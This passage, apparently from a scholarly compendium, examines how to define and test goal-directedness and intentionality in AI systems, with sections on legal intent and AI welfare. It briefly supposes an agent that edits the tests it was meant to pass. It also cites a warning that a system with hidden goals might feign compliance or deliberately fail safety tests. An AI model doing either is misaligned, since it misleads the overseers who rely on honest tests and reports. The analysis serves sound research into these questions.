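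For intentionality, the compendium adopts the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose as a way to decide how much oversight an AI system needs. They make no claim that a system which scores well is conscious or morally responsible. Evaluators give the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** whether it keeps a stable objective despite distractions and attempts to redirect it
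- **Foresight:** whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions, including delayed ones
- **Volition:** whether it starts subtasks or uses tools without a specific instruction
- **Temporal commitment:** whether it maintains its plans over time and through interruptions
- **Coherence:** whether its steps fit its ends and its explanations match its actions

The overall score is the average of the dimension scores. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision, and give it about 3.0, which is level 3. They suggest that at that level a lawyer should have to approve the key clauses. If one evaluator scored one dimension a point lower, the system would score 2.8 and drop to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari call the thresholds provisional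 and acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether evaluators would agree.

The average can also hide the most important fact about a system. One that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2 and reaches level 3 although it anticipates nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this by recommending safeguards based on the separate scores, such as limits on long tasks for a committed system with little foresight. They also suggest lowering a system's foresight score by restricting how far ahead it plans. That would make the contract system less intentional by their measure, but might also make it worse at noticing that a clause will lead to a lawsuit.

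The test relies on behaviour alone so that outsiders can use it without access to a company's model. Yet it gives the lowest score for purpose to a system with no internal representation of a goal, a criterion that concerns more than behaviour. A robot that follows a good enough list of routes could score as highly for foresight as one that predicts its journeys.

### Five machines under five views

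The table applies the main accounts of goal-directedness to five systems. "Disputed" means people could disagree about the verdict even if they knew exactly how the system worked. "Depends" means the verdict varies with facts about the particular system.

| System | Feedback | System-property | Representational | Observer-relative | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
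| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Light-following vehicle | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Route-planning robot | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Language-model agent with tools | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends |

Whether the marble counts as a feedback system depends on whether feedback requires a reading that can be wrong or just a force that opposes the marble's movement. On the system-property view, the marble is both plastic and persistent, so it can be called very slightly goal-directed unless one accepts Nagel's independence condition. Dennett would exclude it because physics predicts its movement at least as well as assuming a goal does. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure can give it a perfect score, because the measure compares predictions based on the goal only with chance.

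If a stored value that the system compares with a reading counts as a representation of a goal, then a thermostat has one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a richer kind of representation, in which goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the single goal of running it without getting injured. A thermostat cannot combine its 20 °C target with the goal of saving gas while a window is open unless an engineer adds a sensor and a rule for that case.

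Whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed under the observer-relative definition is disputed, because "it wants the room at 20 °C" is no shorter or more accurate than "it opens the valve below 20 °C". Dennett was nevertheless willing to treat thermostats as having beliefs and desires. The vehicle is a slightly worse candidate for goal-directedness, because an observer who thinks it wants to reach the light will wrongly expect it to go round a pane of glass.

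The feedback view explains how a delivery robot steers and holds its speed, but not why it chose to cross a footbridge. On the self-maintenance view, an ordinary delivery robot has only the goals people assign to it, but one that repaired its own arms and wheels might have some of its own.

Whether a language-model agent uses feedback depends on what its tools return. An agent that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again is correcting a measured gap, and its measurement can be wrong because a test can be faulty. An agent that sends an email and never learns what happened has no such feedback. An agent's persistence and plasticity depend on which obstacles it can overcome, so an investigator has to block its usual methods and see what it does.

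The agent's goal could be stored in its written task or in the model's internal activity. The written task may be in the agent's instructions or in a file of notes, and an investigator can easily edit the text and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with undesirable internal goals might behave as its developers wish, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. Such an agent would follow an edited note for as long as that was useful to it. Attributing goals to the agent would still be the only practical way to predict most of what it does, because nobody can work out its next action from billions of numbers, but an observer could easily choose the wrong goal.

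Most language-model agents do nothing to keep themselves running. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites OpenLife, a project whose long-running agents update their memories, self-descriptions and policies through experience. If those policies supported one another and grew stronger with use, they would resemble the web of habits that Barandiaran and Rama require. The agents would still depend on other people's computers, but organisms need outside support too, so whether this rules the agents out depends partly on how much support a self-maintaining system may have.

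The cells marked "disputed" all belong to the three simplest systems, whose workings are completely understood, so further experiments on marbles and thermostats would not settle the disputes. An investigator could answer most of the open questions about the language-model agent by testing it.

### What each use of a definition needs

Someone who wants to predict a system's behaviour in new conditions needs to know how persistent it is and what means it has. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. A persistent agent will keep working after its first repair fails. But if it can also edit the tests, it may make them easier to pass. An observer who knew the agent's goal and persistence but not its means would miss this possibility. Predicting the agent's behaviour in this way doesn't require knowing whether it has anything to lose.

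Legal intent depends much less on persistence. A person who throws a stone at a window on impulse intends to break it, even if the intention lasts only a second. A faulty thermostat may overheat a nursery all night, but we wouldn't say it intended to. Intent depends on whether the system foresaw the outcome and chose its action to bring it about. A low score for temporal commitment on the Functional Intentionality Test would therefore be a poor reason to conclude that a harmful act was unintended.

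Lawyers disagree about whether AI systems can have legally relevant intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that people do. Liability in criminal law, copyright and free speech law often depends on intention, so these laws might grant immunity when an AI agent causes harm. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the difficulty is smaller because intent in law has never been simply a description of someone's inner state. The law uses intent to decide whether an act, such as agreeing to a contract, has legal effect, and to assign blame and manage risk. They point out that courts routinely infer intent, impute it and even treat it as a fiction.

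However flexible the law is, courts usually have to judge a particular act. Suppose the contract-drafting system inserts a clause that exposes its client to a large penalty. Its place at level 3 shows that it can pursue objectives in an organised way, but not whether it was trying to harm the client. Ward and colleagues' definition is closer to what a court needs, because it would show whether the system chose the clause at least partly to bring about the penalty. But the definition assumes that a system uses a causal model of its surroundings and makes the best choice even when conditions change, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do this.

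A system's scores for persistence or foresight would not show whether anything matters to it. On Bedau's account, a plant has interests even though it foresees nothing. The delivery robot plans its route but loses nothing if the parcel never arrives. Barandiaran and Rama say that intentional behaviour can characteristically go well or badly, but observe that such judgements are awkward for sciences that describe only what happens.

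*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* proposes tests that come closer to this question. They cover whether what an agent stores about itself guides its actions, whether the same self continues after a change, and how similar two copies are. Researchers could adapt them to find out whether a group of agents treats past commitments as its own. According to the paper, many current language-model agents with memory will probably pass the basic versions, which suggests that these are not hard to pass. If an investigator deleted an agent's record of its promises and the agent stopped keeping them, that would show the record had been guiding it. To call the deletion a loss for the agent, the investigator would also need an account of what gives a system interests.
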